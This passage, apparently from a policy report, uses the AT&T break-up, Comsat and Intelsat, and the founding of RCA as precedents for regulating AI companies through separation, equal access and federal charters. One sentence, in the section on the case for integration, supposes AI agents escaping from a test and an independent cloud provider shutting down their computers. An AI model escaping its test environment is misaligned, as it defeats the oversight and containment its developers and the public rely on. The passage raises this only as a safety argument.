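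The second inquiry produced a clearer rule in 1980. It kept regulation for "basic" services, which carried a customer's information without changing it, and exempted "enhanced" services, which did something more, such as storing a message or letting a caller search a database. AT&T could offer enhanced services and customers' equipment only through a separate subsidiary. The rule allowed internet providers in the 1990s to lease ordinary telephone lines without becoming regulated carriers.

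The clearer rule also had drawbacks. Voicemail counted as an enhanced service because it stored the caller's message, so AT&T could not simply build it into the network, where it might have been cheapest to provide. In 1986 the FCC decided to replace the requirement for separate subsidiaries with accounting and access rules, but an appeals court threw out that decision in 1990 because the agency had not justified it properly.

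A rule that confined AI developers to selling models would raise the same problem. Answering a question from what the model learned in training might count as basic, and running a web search first might count as enhanced. But developers increasingly train their models to use search and other tools, so the rule would split a single product into two categories. The FCC needed nine years to replace its first definition, and AI products change much faster than telephone services did.

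### The break-up of 1984

The 1982 decree required divestiture and imposed new line-of-business restrictions. On 1 January 1984, AT&T's local operating companies became seven independent regional companies. AT&T kept its long-distance network, Western Electric and Bell Labs. The decree also released AT&T from most of the limits imposed in 1956, which may have been one reason it agreed.

The regional companies had to give every long-distance carrier equal access, so subscribers could choose a carrier and reach it without dialling extra digits. The decree kept the regional companies out of manufacturing because each still had a local monopoly. If one had started making switchboards, it would have had the same reason as Bell to refuse switchboards from other manufacturers.

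Independent local companies bought a smaller share of their equipment from Western Electric. Watzinger and Schnitzer cite a study which found that this share fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. The number of companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue also fell, from about 90% in 1984 to about half in the mid-1990s.

### Patents after the break-up

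To test whether the break-up also led to more innovation, Watzinger and Schnitzer used the patent classification system, which sorts inventions into narrow technology groups. They counted a group as telecommunications if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974. They compared patenting in the 232 groups that qualified with patenting in 6,144 others from the same broader categories. If the break-up had made no difference, patenting should have grown at a similar pace in both.

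The two sets kept pace from 1974 until 1981, the last year before the settlement. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed 19% more successful patent applications a year in the telecommunications groups than the comparison predicted (95% confidence interval, 7% to 31%). That is about 1,065 more patents a year, or 2.6% of the American total. The inventions also became more varied, with patents appearing in about 7% more of the subdivisions within each group.

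Companies outside Bell produced the whole increase. About 63% of it came from companies that already held patents, which suggests that many capable competitors had been waiting for a chance to sell. Watzinger and Schnitzer also looked at the 1911 break-up of Standard Oil, which had used its control of oil transport against other refiners. Patenting in oil technology rose by about 15% after the break-up.

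The rise of computing might explain some of the increase in telecommunications patents, but Watzinger and Schnitzer still found an increase of 16% when they excluded patents on software and data services. Telecommunications companies outside Bell also raised their research spending from about 4% of sales to 6%, so the increase did not come only from patenting a larger share of their inventions. Some inventors may have moved into telecommunications from the comparison fields, and the method would count each move twice, as a gain for telecommunications and a loss for the comparison fields. The study also cannot separate the effect of divestiture from the effects of equal access and the manufacturing ban, because the decree imposed all three together.

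The effect on Bell itself is harder to estimate because there was no second Bell to compare it with. Watzinger and Schnitzer built an artificial Bell by combining the patent counts of IBM (49%), Kodak (40%) and General Electric (11%), which together matched Bell's record up to 1981. After the break-up, Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than the artificial Bell, a drop equal to 24% of Bell's earlier average. But their output of the most important patents, the top tenth by later citations, rose by about 16 a year compared with another artificial Bell.

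These figures depend heavily on the companies in the mixture. The Justice Department dropped its own suit against IBM on the day AT&T settled, and IBM may have patented more after that threat ended. If so, 24% overstates the fall. The increase in important patents is more surprising, though it fits what economists call the replacement effect, in which a monopolist gains little from a new product that takes sales from its old one. Bell Labs had an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T kept it secret because managers expected people to telephone less if someone might record them. In an article about their findings, Schnitzer and Watzinger add that AT&T took seven decades to offer telephones in any colour but black.

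### Bell Labs after the break-up

Bell Labs at first seemed to have survived the break-up well. *Fortune* reported in 1989 that AT&T's research budget had risen from about $2 billion at the break-up to $2.7 billion, and that a tenth of the laboratory's money still went to basic research. Watzinger and Schnitzer count four Nobel Prizes for work done there between 1982 and 1990. However, one was for a discovery published in 1982, before the break-up took effect, and a laboratory can rely for years on people it hired in better times.

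Research fared worse over the longer term. In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business, along with most of Bell Labs, as Lucent. Lucent nearly collapsed after the telecommunications boom ended in 2001, and merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. Two years later the merged company gave up basic research in physics, the field that had produced the transistor. The National Academies warned in 2006 that American telecommunications research as a whole had moved from long-term work to short-term projects.

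Patent counts up to 1990 could not have shown this decline, and later counts might not show it either, because a company can patent many small improvements while abandoning the research that would matter in 20 years. But the break-up only partly explains the decline. IBM, which had not been broken up, also cut back its basic research in the 1990s. Competition in long-distance service would probably have reduced the money available for Bell Labs even if AT&T had kept its local companies.

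The telephone companies came back together. Southwestern Bell, one of the seven regional companies, acquired two of the others in the late 1990s. In 2005 it bought AT&T and took its name. The new AT&T acquired a third regional company, BellSouth, at the end of 2006. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) concludes that "scale won". That is true of the companies that carry calls, but neither AT&T nor Verizon, the other large successor, has gone back to making telephone equipment. The separation that opened the equipment market has lasted more than 40 years, even though the decree that imposed it ended long ago.

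### Foreclosure in AI

AI companies now have similar conflicts of interest at two points. First, the large cloud companies own stakes in the developers that rent their computers. According to Ramzanali's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion into Anthropic, and Alphabet at least $2 billion into Anthropic. The Federal Trade Commission found that cloud companies gave better prices to business partners, especially the developers they had invested in. One cloud company had also pushed a start-up down the queue for scarce chips to serve a large AI developer.

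Second, developers compete with their own customers, as Anthropic does with Windsurf and other makers of coding tools. In January 2026 Anthropic limited xAI's use of Claude through Cursor, an independent coding tool. Ramzanali and Rajan consider this an abuse because Anthropic was blocking its customer's customer. But xAI also builds frontier models, so Anthropic had an obvious reason not to help it. OpenAI's investment in Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, is a better example of a conflict of interest. It gives OpenAI a reason to favour Harvey over other legal start-ups, though nobody has shown that it does.

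Frontier developers lack Bell's strongest motive for foreclosure, because nobody caps their prices. If Anthropic wanted more money from coding companies, it could charge them more for Claude. Competition can hold down prices much as a cap does, and Brookings expects it to push developers into applications, where customers find it harder to switch. But if competition among models is that strong, a start-up cut off by one developer can buy from another. A developer therefore gains most by excluding an application company when the developer's model is clearly the best.

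Price regulation would make this worse. If Congress capped the price of tokens but not of coding tools, every developer would have a reason to save its best model for its own tools. Any law that regulated the price of AI models would therefore also need a rule on equal access or separation.

### Proposals to separate AI businesses

Congress has often forbidden companies to own businesses that depend on them. In 1906, for example, it barred railways from owning the coal mines whose coal they carried. The proposals for AI differ on which businesses to separate. Ramzanali would separate companies that rent out computing power from those that make models and applications. The two sides could not share staff or directors. Private data centres would be exempt, because many ordinary companies run their own computers without harming anyone.

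*After the AI Crash* (2026) goes further and would bar any company that makes AI software from owning data centres, chip businesses or power plants. It compares this to the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated commercial from investment banks. Its main concern is that a financial crash in one market would spread to the others. Chip and cloud companies invest in AI developers, which spend the money on chips and computing, so optimism about AI models inflates demand for hardware. It also discusses a finer division into chips, clouds, models and applications, but concedes that splitting models from applications may be too difficult at present.

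| Proposal | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clouds from models and applications | Splits Google Cloud from Gemini and its applications | Keeps its private data centres | Little change |
| Separate AI software from hardware | Gives up its cloud, chips and data centres | Gives up its data centres | Leaves its data-centre ventures |
| Separate models from applications too | Also splits Gemini from Search and Gmail | Also splits its models from Facebook | Also splits ChatGPT from the GPT models |

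The ban on owning hardware is too broad as written. It would cover any company that makes "software that uses or embeds AI", so a hospital that wrote its own AI scheduling program might have to sell its servers. Ramzanali's exemption for private data centres avoids this, but it would reward companies for building computers nobody else can rent.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat whose Seattle district includes Amazon's headquarters, has introduced a legislative framework that would require every AI company to hold a federal charter and would impose structural separation (*Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*, 2026). On 1 December 2026, an interviewer asked her whether Amazon Web Services would have to choose between its cloud infrastructure and its AI systems. She said it would, according to *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style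 Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026).

The closest equivalent of Bell's confinement is keeping model developers out of other AI markets altogether, which the AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists as a possible separation. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, prefer a ban on unjust discrimination, which would let developers keep their applications.

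Separation probably needs a new law, because judges have become reluctant to order it. Two federal judges have found that Google holds illegal monopolies, one in search and the other in advertising technology, and neither broke up the company (Hendrix, 2026, *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*).

### The case for integration

The main objection to separation is that profitable businesses pay for AI research. Cloud computing brought in about 60% of Amazon's operating income in the year to March 2025, and Google can pay for Gemini out of its profits from search. If cloud companies could not invest in developers, the developers would have to raise money from other investors. Anthropic did this when it listed its shares, but it was the market leader, and a newer company might not be able to. *After the AI Crash* argues that losing this easy money would be an advantage,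 since outside investors would have less reason to approve a data centre just to create orders for their own chips.

Ramzanali argues that shareholders might even gain from a break-up. They would own shares in both halves, and a separate cloud company could win customers that now avoid buying from a competitor. This may be right, but then it is unclear why the companies have not split already. Their managers may like running large companies, or may know that the parts are worth more together.

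Integration can also have technical benefits. Brookings, which favours strict rules on access, accepts that it can bring "efficiencies, performance gains, and improved safety". An integrated company can design its chips and models for each other and protect model weights without trusting another company's staff. But contracts can provide some of these benefits. Anthropic, for example, trains its models on computers that belong to Amazon and Google.

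An independent cloud company might improve safety. It could keep its own records of what a developer's agents did, and shut down the computers the agents were running on if they escaped from a test. It would have less reason than the developer to hide an accident, although it would still want to keep a large customer. If Congress separated cloud companies from developers, it could also require companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to keep such records.

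Schnitzer and Watzinger think the lesson of Bell applies where a company controls something essential and competitors are ready to enter once it stops excluding them. AI applications have plenty of competitors, but no AI developer controls access to customers as Bell did through its local networks. Cloud computing is closer to a bottleneck, although Amazon, the largest provider, had only 29% of the market in late 2025. The evidence from Bell therefore supports limits on cloud companies' stakes in AI developers better than it supports separating ChatGPT from the model behind it.

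For models and applications, a separate subsidiary like the one the FCC required in 1980 would be less drastic. Anthropic's coding business would buy access to Claude on the same published terms as Cursor. Equal prices would not be enough, because the subsidiary's payments would go to its own parent, which could let it run at a loss. The regulator would also have to check that the subsidiary's prices covered what an outsider would pay for the same use of the model. A $20 subscription that typically used $50 worth of tokens would fail that test.

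## Comsat, a private company chartered by Congress

Congress wrote the rules for the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, before the company existed, whereas a consent decree or a break-up changes an existing company.

### Private or public ownership

AT&T expected to run satellites much as it ran its undersea cables. In the summer of 1960 it told the FCC that it planned an international system. A year later it agreed to build a satellite, Telstar, at its own expense for NASA to launch.

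William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) explains why the Kennedy administration disliked AT&T's plan. The company's satellites would have moved across the sky, so each country would have needed an expensive ground station to follow them. Most international calls went between the United States and Europe, which gave AT&T little reason to serve the poor countries that the administration hoped to win over from the Soviet Union. The State Department also didn't want a telephone company conducting Cold War diplomacy.

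*An Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between Comsat and Intelsat* (Shifflet, 1985) describes the three bills that Congress considered in early 1962. The FCC supported one that would have given the satellite system to the telephone and telegraph companies. Another, backed by Senator Estes Kefauver, called for government ownership. Its supporters argued that taxpayers had already paid for much of the research, and they feared that AT&T would dominate a private company and hold back new technology to protect its existing equipment. Kennedy proposed a compromise, a private company that would sell shares to the public as well as to the carriers. He argued that the system was "by nature a Government-created monopoly", so it would be wrong to let a few companies own all of it.

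Kefauver's allies filibustered the bill in the Senate. The Senate voted 63 to 27 to end the debate, the first time it had stopped a filibuster since 1927, and Kennedy signed the act on 31 August. Five committees had held 21 days of hearings in the summer of 1961, before anyone had introduced a bill, so ownership had received more attention than most questions do. Shifflet nevertheless thinks that Congress rushed because of the space race.

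### The terms of the charter

In the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, the U.S. Congress directed Comsat to work with other countries to build a commercial satellite system "as expeditiously as practicable" and to serve poor countries as well as rich ones. The company would operate for profit and would not be a government agency.

The act reserved half the shares for carriers that the FCC approved. The public could buy the other half, but no investor outside the carriers could own more than 10% of the company. The board had fifteen members, all American citizens. The carriers elected six, the other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three to three-year terms with the Senate's consent. To limit AT&T's influence, the act barred any one carrier from voting for more than three candidates.

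Several officials and agencies received powers over the company.

| Official or agency | Main powers over Comsat |
|---|---|
| President | Appoint three directors; supervise the company's relations with foreign governments; report to Congress every January |
| State Department | Advise on foreign negotiations, which Comsat had to disclose; ask the FCC to require service to a particular country |
| NASA | Launch satellites at Comsat's expense; help with research; advise the FCC on technology |
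| FCC | Regulate prices; guarantee carriers equal access; approve technical designs, ground stations, borrowing and later share issues; order the company to expand |
| Attorney general | Ask a court to stop conduct inconsistent with the act's purposes |

The government could order Comsat to do things as well as forbid them. The FCC could make it add capacity, and the secretary of state could have it open a route that made no commercial sense. The attorney general's power was also unusually broad, because he could take Comsat to court even if it had not broken a specific rule. Congress reserved the right to amend or repeal the act at any time, so investors knew the terms might change.

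### Carriers and public directors on the board

Comsat sold ten million shares at $20 each in June 1964, and on the first day investors ordered more shares than it was offering. More than 130,000 people bought the public half, and 163 carriers bought the rest. AT&T took 29% of the company. The voting limit held AT&T to three directors, but AT&T was also Comsat's largest customer and, through its cables, its main competitor.

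AT&T had a financial reason to prefer the cables. It could include a cable in its rate base and earn a regulated return on it, but the act kept voting shares in Comsat out of any carrier's rate base. AT&T could earn only dividends on them, and Comsat paid none until October 1970.

The FCC added to the carriers' advantage. The act allowed Comsat to sell to other authorised customers, but in 1966 the commission ruled that the company should normally sell only to carriers. This made Comsat a wholesaler to companies that had seats on its board. That December the commission also cut Comsat's ownership of the American ground stations from 100% to 50% and gave the rest to the carriers.

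The first three public directors had demanding jobs elsewhere. George Meany headed the American labour federation, Clark Kerr was president of the University of California, and Frederic Donner was chairman of General Motors. The act gave them no veto, no staff and no separate duty to the public, so the twelve elected directors could always outvote them. Presidents could also use the seats as political favours. In May 1972 Richard Nixon chose Frank Fitzsimmons, the leader of the Teamsters union, to succeed Meany, and two months later the union endorsed Nixon for re-election. Nothing in the act would have prevented a bargain, though the timing does not prove there was one.

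The carriers gradually sold their shares. By the end of 1972 about 60 of them held 30% of Comsat, and AT&T owned nearly all of that 30%. AT&T sold its stake in 1973, and by 1977 the carriers together held less than 1%. Congress had by then amended the act so that the carriers lost board seats as their holdings shrank, from six directors at 45% or more to none below 8%. This solved the conflict of interest on the board, but the FCC's rules still made Comsat depend on the carriers for its sales.

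### Manager and majority owner of Intelsat

Comsat first hoped to sign a separate agreement with each foreign country, as AT&T had done for cables, but the Europeans insisted on negotiating as a group. In August 1964 the United States and its partners set up Intelsat, an international consortium that would own the satellites. Comsat represented the United States and managed the system.

Each member's votes depended on its investment, which depended on its expected use of the system. The planners estimated this use from existing telephone traffic, which favoured countries that already had good cables. Comsat started with about 60% of the votes, and a limit on new members' shares guaranteed that it would keep a majority. But on important questions it also needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. For budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60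 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it.

As manager, Comsat recommended the satellites and placed the contracts, and most of the work went to American companies. Shifflet reports that foreign firms received 2.3% of the work on the second generation of satellites and 4.6% on the third. Their share rose to 36% for the first four satellites of the next series, then fell below 10% after Comsat complained of delays and technical faults. European manufacturers protested that Europe supplied 28% of the capital and received less than 4% of the spending. Washington also withheld technical information, saying it could help someone build missiles. The technology was similar to that used in missiles, but some members suspected that this was an excuse to protect an American monopoly.

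In *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry*, Pelton recalls another quarrel from his time at Comsat in the 1960s. NASA wanted Intelsat to build a modest new satellite quickly for the American space programme. The Swiss representative, Reinhold Steiner, objected that this would delay a much larger satellite that could serve more of Europe. Comsat, whose vice president chaired the meeting, got its way.

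The United States had reached an agreement quickly in 1964 partly by promising to renegotiate the terms later. The new agreement took effect in February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system, and gave every member government one vote in a new assembly. By 1979 Intelsat's own staff had taken over management, which had been Comsat's main job, though Comsat remained the largest investor.

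### More capacity and lower prices

Comsat put its first satellite, Early Bird, into orbit in April 1965. The satellite could carry 240 telephone calls or one television channel, and only five countries had access to it. Intelsat covered the globe by 1 July 1969, nineteen days before it carried pictures of the first Moon landing. According to an anniversary history published by Comsat (1978), the latest satellites could carry 6,000 calls as well as television, and about 120 countries and territories used the system full-time.

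According to Pelton, Intelsat charged $64,000 a year for a voice circuit at first and $10,000 by the early 1980s, a fall of 84% before adjusting for inflation. Callers saved less. According to Comsat's history, a call from New York to London cost $12 before Early Bird and $5 or less in 1978. The telephone monopolies that bought the circuits kept much of the benefit, and in many countries they used it to subsidise other services.

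The charter was only partly responsible for the technical progress. Hughes Aircraft had developed Early Bird's design with NASA money before Comsat existed, and Comsat had to buy through competitive tenders. Comsat's structure also did not make it eager to cut prices. Pelton remembers a colleague joking about an invention called "Bust Us", which would make the satellites ten times as efficient and force the company to cut its rates by the same factor.

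Comsat charged customers for ten years before the FCC finished its first investigation of the prices. Hearings began in March 1972 and the decision came in December 1975. Comsat wanted its rate base to include the profits it had failed to earn in its early years, when it had satellites but few customers. The FCC refused, removing more than half of the proposed rate base. It also objected that Comsat had raised all its money from shareholders, who expected higher returns than lenders did. The FCC calculated the allowed return as if Comsat had borrowed 45% of its capital at 10.2% and needed to earn 11.3% for shareholders on the rest, for an overall return of 10.8%.

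An appeals court upheld most of the decision in October 1977 but gave Comsat time to take on debt. By then the company was setting aside the disputed revenue for possible refunds, and the two sides settled in 1978. The precedent should worry AI investors, who have accepted years of losses in the hope of large profits later. A commission that followed this ruling might never let a developer recover those losses from its customers.

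### New businesses, new competitors

In 1973 Comsat set up a subsidiary for work outside Intelsat. It leased satellites to AT&T, connected ships for the US Navy, and joined IBM and the insurer Aetna in a network for large businesses. Shifflet suggests that Comsat moved into these markets because it was losing its majority and its management role at Intelsat. The dates only partly support this explanation, since Comsat first proposed a domestic service in 1966, three years before talks on a new Intelsat agreement began.

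Shifflet also offers the simpler explanation that a company created to make a profit will look for one wherever its charter allows. Comsat's charter allowed "research and development related to its mission", which could describe almost any venture. In 1980 the FCC proposed splitting the company in two so that its other businesses would not distract it from Intelsat. The split did not happen, and Comsat moved further from its mission. In 1989 it bought a controlling stake in the Denver Nuggets, a basketball team.

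Intelsat's near-monopoly also weakened. In the 1980s a start-up called PanAmSat and four other companies asked the FCC for permission to launch competing international satellites. The 1962 act allowed additional systems if they were "required in the national interest", and in 1984 President Reagan declared that they were. At first the newcomers could sell private networks to businesses but could not carry ordinary public calls. In the 1990s much of Intelsat's telephone traffic moved to fibre-optic cables.

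The ORBIT Act of 2000 pushed Intelsat to become a private company and removed the limits on who could own Comsat. Lockheed Martin, a defence contractor that had bought 49% of Comsat in 1999, acquired the rest in August 2000. It paid about $2.7 billion in all, but decided in 2001 to close its telecommunications division. Intelsat, which became private that year, bought Lockheed's business of providing Intelsat services in 2002. SES, a competitor from Luxembourg, bought Intelsat in July 2025.

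### Whether the charter held satellites back

The charter let AT&T own Comsat shares and ground stations but required it to get international satellite capacity from Comsat. Critics could say this shut out the company most ready to build. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that AT&T would probably have been the quickest to offer an international service, though not a global one. The delay was probably short, since Early Bird began commercial service three years after the experimental Telstar.

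Comsat also got a better system. When it sold its shares, it expected to need a large fleet of satellites in low orbits, but it later adopted Hughes's design. Hughes's satellites stay above the same point on the equator, so three can cover most of the world and ground antennas hardly need to move. Comsat could switch easily because it had built nothing. AT&T had spent years on satellites that moved across the sky and might have taken longer to give them up, though any company would have found NASA's tests of the Hughes design hard to ignore.

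The charge that the charter delayed domestic service is stronger. According to a Comsat history of its first decade, the company asked to serve the United States in August 1966 and waited until December 1972 for the FCC's approval. Canada had launched its own domestic satellite a month earlier. The act left room for domestic service but did not specify who could provide it, so Comsat, AT&T and the broadcasters fought over the market while advisers to two presidents studied it. The FCC eventually opened it to any qualified company. Western Union, a telegraph company with no special charter, launched the first American domestic satellite in 1974, and Comsat followed in 1976. A clearer statute would have left less to argue about, but the FCC and the White House caused most of the delay.

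### "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill and Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, wrote about Intelsat as a possible model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically important mental work. They argue only that Intelsat shows such a project is feasible, not that it is desirable. Governments created Intelsat within two years of the American statute, and it achieved global coverage five years after that. The governments moved quickly because few countries took part in the first talks and they left the hardest questions for later.

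MacAskill went further in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a detailed design that he presents as work in progress. He tentatively favours an international project, partly because a project without competitors could slow down. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more existing developers and agree not to train models above a certain size without the project's permission.

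| Shareholder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders | 15% |
| All countries that follow the rules | 10% |
| Other countries, companies and individuals that buy in | 23% |

The United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States might meet the first condition alone, because companies and individuals could buy shares but not vote them. If they bought the whole 23% and the project counted only countries' shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5% of the votes. It would then need at least five other founders to agree, but the draft treaty attached to the proposal omits that condition, so under the treaty the American government might be able to release the weights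 by itself.

The most serious objection to copying Intelsat is that the weights could spread. Intelsat's members had a right to its inventions and technical data, and the worst likely result was a foreign competitor. A similar right to an AGI project's weights would give many governments, and anyone who hacked them, a copy that nobody could take back. MacAskill and Hadshar left this problem for future work in 2025. The later design would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require at least six founders to agree.

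This would protect a stored copy well. But the computers that run a model need its weights in usable form, and half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States. Unless the chips could keep the weights encrypted while they worked, a thief would only need to break into the least secure site. MacAskill acknowledges that more participants could make security harder. But one well-guarded project might be safer than several companies with their own copies, and governments with a share in it would have less reason to build or publish rival models. That incentive would apply only to countries that take part. The project could refuse to trade with a country whose companies published powerful models, but the models would still be available.

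The promise to renegotiate later would also be hard to repeat. The United States accepted a smaller vote in Intelsat because it expected its technical lead to shrink anyway. A government that led in AGI might expect its lead to grow, as MacAskill and Hadshar recognise, and its partners would have little power to hold it to its promise.

### Federal charters for AI companies

Comsat's charter created one company and gave it a privileged position, whereas Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would require every AI company to have a charter to do business in the United States. She compares this to the charters of national banks, combined with the testing the government requires for nuclear materials.

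Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would approve any company worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would approve smaller ones. Charters would last ten years. Each board would include a specialist in technical safety, a union representative and an advocate for the public interest. Executives would certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that the company was safe and obeying the rules. Federal inspectors could order a shutdown.

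In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal argues that requiring a charter would let the government act before AI causes harm. That is an advantage over a lawsuit. California says OpenAI withheld records from inspectors, which would be harder for a company that needed permission to operate.

The role for Congress is the weakest part. A Treasury official charters national banks without a congressional vote on each one. Many AI start-ups are worth more than $1 billion, so legislators might have to consider dozens of charters, and each vote would invite lobbying and demands for favours. An expiring charter can also become a political weapon. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank of the United States, the country's largest bank, and made the fight a theme of that year's election. An agency that applied published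 standards, with appeals to a court, would be less exposed to these pressures.

The framework also doesn't define "AI company". A broad definition could cover almost any business that writes its own software, while a narrow one might miss a company that only adapts other developers' models. Jayapal has not yet introduced a bill, so there is still time to decide on a definition.

Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who ran for the Senate in Michigan in 2026, proposed that every frontier developer become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance its public mission against profit. The requirement alone would change little at Anthropic or at OpenAI's business, which already have this form. The directors' duty is also hard to enforce because in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue directors for neglecting the mission.

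*First, Do No Harm*, the plan on the Abdul for Senate website, has a much stronger provision. The public would appoint or elect a bare majority of each frontier developer's directors, and those directors could not work for a major technology company afterwards. El-Sayed also supports Sanders's plan for the public to own half the shares. Together, these measures would nearly turn the developers into state enterprises with private investors, although El-Sayed presents them as a form of chartering.

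### Who chooses the directors

Anthropic already has directors whom ordinary shareholders do not choose. According to *Fortune*'s account of its stock-market filing in October 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The trustees are not allowed to hold shares directly. On nearly all other shareholder votes, a single share held by a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote.

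| Company or proposal | Directors meant to protect the public | Who chooses them | Could they outvote the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comsat, 1964 | 3 of 15 | The president, with the Senate's consent | No |
| Anthropic | A majority | The trust | Yes |
| Jayapal | At least one for safety, though the union and public-interest seats also serve this purpose | Not yet settled | Only on a very small board |
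| El-Sayed | A bare majority | Public officials or voters | Yes |

The directors chosen by Anthropic's trust hold the majority that Comsat's public directors lacked. If they agreed that a model was too dangerous, they could stop its release or replace the chief executive. But no voter or public official chooses the trustees. Meany and Kerr were appointed by a president whom voters could remove, and the Senate could question them in public before they took office.

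The trust also depends on Anthropic's own corporate documents, which the company can amend. Comsat's shareholders could not have abolished the president's three seats, because only Congress could change the act. Congress could give the trust similar protection by forbidding Anthropic to weaken it without an official's consent. Shareholders would lose little of what they have now, and the president would not choose directors.

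An independent majority may still be reluctant to act. Directors usually learn about a model from the managers they supervise, and they know that the company could lose its lead during a long delay. Comsat's public directors had even fewer resources. Whoever appoints them, directors would need their own technical staff and a right to hear from the company's safety researchers without a manager present.

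### Companies that already have owners

When Comsat received its certificate of incorporation in 1963, it had no staff, money or facilities. Congress could divide the shares between the carriers and the public because nobody owned any yet. Investors in 1964 could read the terms before buying shares, including the clause that let Congress change them.

AI companies already have founders, employees and investors who bought shares on terms different from Comsat's. Anthropic alone is worth about $2.2 trillion, roughly a thousand times what Comsat raised, even in today's money. Congress could add three public directors to its board without taking much from shareholders, but Comsat's other rules would be more disruptive. A 10% limit on individual holdings might force large investors to sell, and reserving half the shares for one group would either transfer more than a trillion dollars from current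 owners or require a buyer with that much to spend. The owners would demand compensation and could afford a long court fight.

The government also has less to offer AI developers than it had to offer satellite companies. In the 1960s it controlled all the American rockets that could launch a satellite, so a company that rejected its terms could not reach orbit. AI developers rent or own their computers and already sell their products around the world.

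Comsat is therefore a better model for a new company than for an existing one. For example, Congress could charter a company to run secure sites where any developer could test a dangerous model at a regulated price. Congress could reserve half the shares for developers and leave the other half to the public, much as the 1962 act divided Comsat's shares, but it should not copy the rule that gave Comsat's customers six seats on the board. Directors chosen by developers would have a conflict of interest because their companies would have models waiting for approval, just as AT&T's directors had one because AT&T owned competing cables.

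## Companies on which the military depends

Congress set Comsat's terms in a public statute, but the armed forces have usually made looser bargains with private companies. A company does work that the state needs and cannot easily do itself, and in return officials protect it from threats such as foreign competitors, liability claims or antitrust suits. This protection is often unwritten. The aircraft patent pool of 1917 was a modest example of such a bargain. The Navy's part in founding the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) and AT&T's management of a nuclear weapons laboratory were larger ones.

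### The Navy and the founding of RCA

In early 1919 General Electric was about to sell British Marconi the best long-distance radio transmitter of the time, the Alexanderson alternator, which produced continuous radio waves strong enough to cross an ocean. Marconi wanted exclusive use of it and offered about $3 million for 24 machines, then another $1 million towards the cost of developing them. Britain already dominated the world's undersea cables, and the US Navy did not want it to dominate radio as well.

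Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, describes how naval officers stopped the sale. The navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, wanted the government to own radio but could not persuade Congress. On 7 and 8 April, Rear Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper met General Electric's directors in New York and appealed to their patriotism. Bullard privately told one director, Owen Young, that President Woodrow Wilson wanted an American radio company. The directors broke off the talks with Marconi. The evidence for Wilson's message comes mainly from accounts Young and Wilson's doctor gave many years later, when Wilson and Bullard were dead, so it is hard to know how firm the instruction was.

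General Electric had now spent over $1 million on a machine it could not sell. Young was willing to start a radio company but thought it would fail without a government charter that gave it a monopoly, and the Navy helped draft one. Daniels believed he had the authority to sign it, but he held off because it would create a monopoly and he wanted to consult the cabinet and Congress first. General Electric went ahead without the charter and bought British Marconi's shares in American Marconi, whose stations and staff became the core of RCA in October 1919.

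The government got an American company in RCA. Only US citizens could be its directors or officers, and foreigners could vote no more than 20% of its shares. RCA also invited the president to name a naval officer who would give the government's views at board meetings. Wilson approved Bullard, who attended 29 of 32 meetings. But the government had no shares, no vote and no right to use RCA's patents. The Navy owned more than 140 radio patents and would license them to any American company that licensed its own in return, but RCA refused to do so.

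Congress could have kept radio under American control without favouring one company. The Radio Act of 1927 denied station licences to any company in which foreigners could vote more than a fifth of the shares. In the Navy's defence, no such law existed in 1919, and the British might have acquired the alternators before Congress could pass one.

### The radio patent pool

Several companies held patents on parts of a radio system, but none had enough to build a complete one. The three-element vacuum tube, which amplified weak signals, was the worst difficulty. Manufacturers had been able to make it during the war because the government shielded them from patent suits, but that protection had ended. In January 1920 the Navy asked General Electric and AT&T to settle their differences. In July they agreed to share their radio patents and divide the field between telegraphy and telephony, and AT&T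 bought shares in RCA. Westinghouse joined in June 1921, after buying enough patents to give the others a reason to include it. General Electric would make 60% of the equipment and Westinghouse 40%, and RCA would sell it.

The pool made it legal to produce good tubes again, but it also gave RCA control of their sale. RCA refused to supply competing radio operators, and it supplied shipowners only if they bought or leased its equipment or used its maintenance service. Hooper complained to Young in December 1920 and was asked to be patient. A month later he wrote that RCA's staff had begun dictating what equipment the Navy could have. In June 1921 Hooper still thought a monopoly was necessary, but that December he told Senator Elihu Root that monopoly was "a very bad thing".

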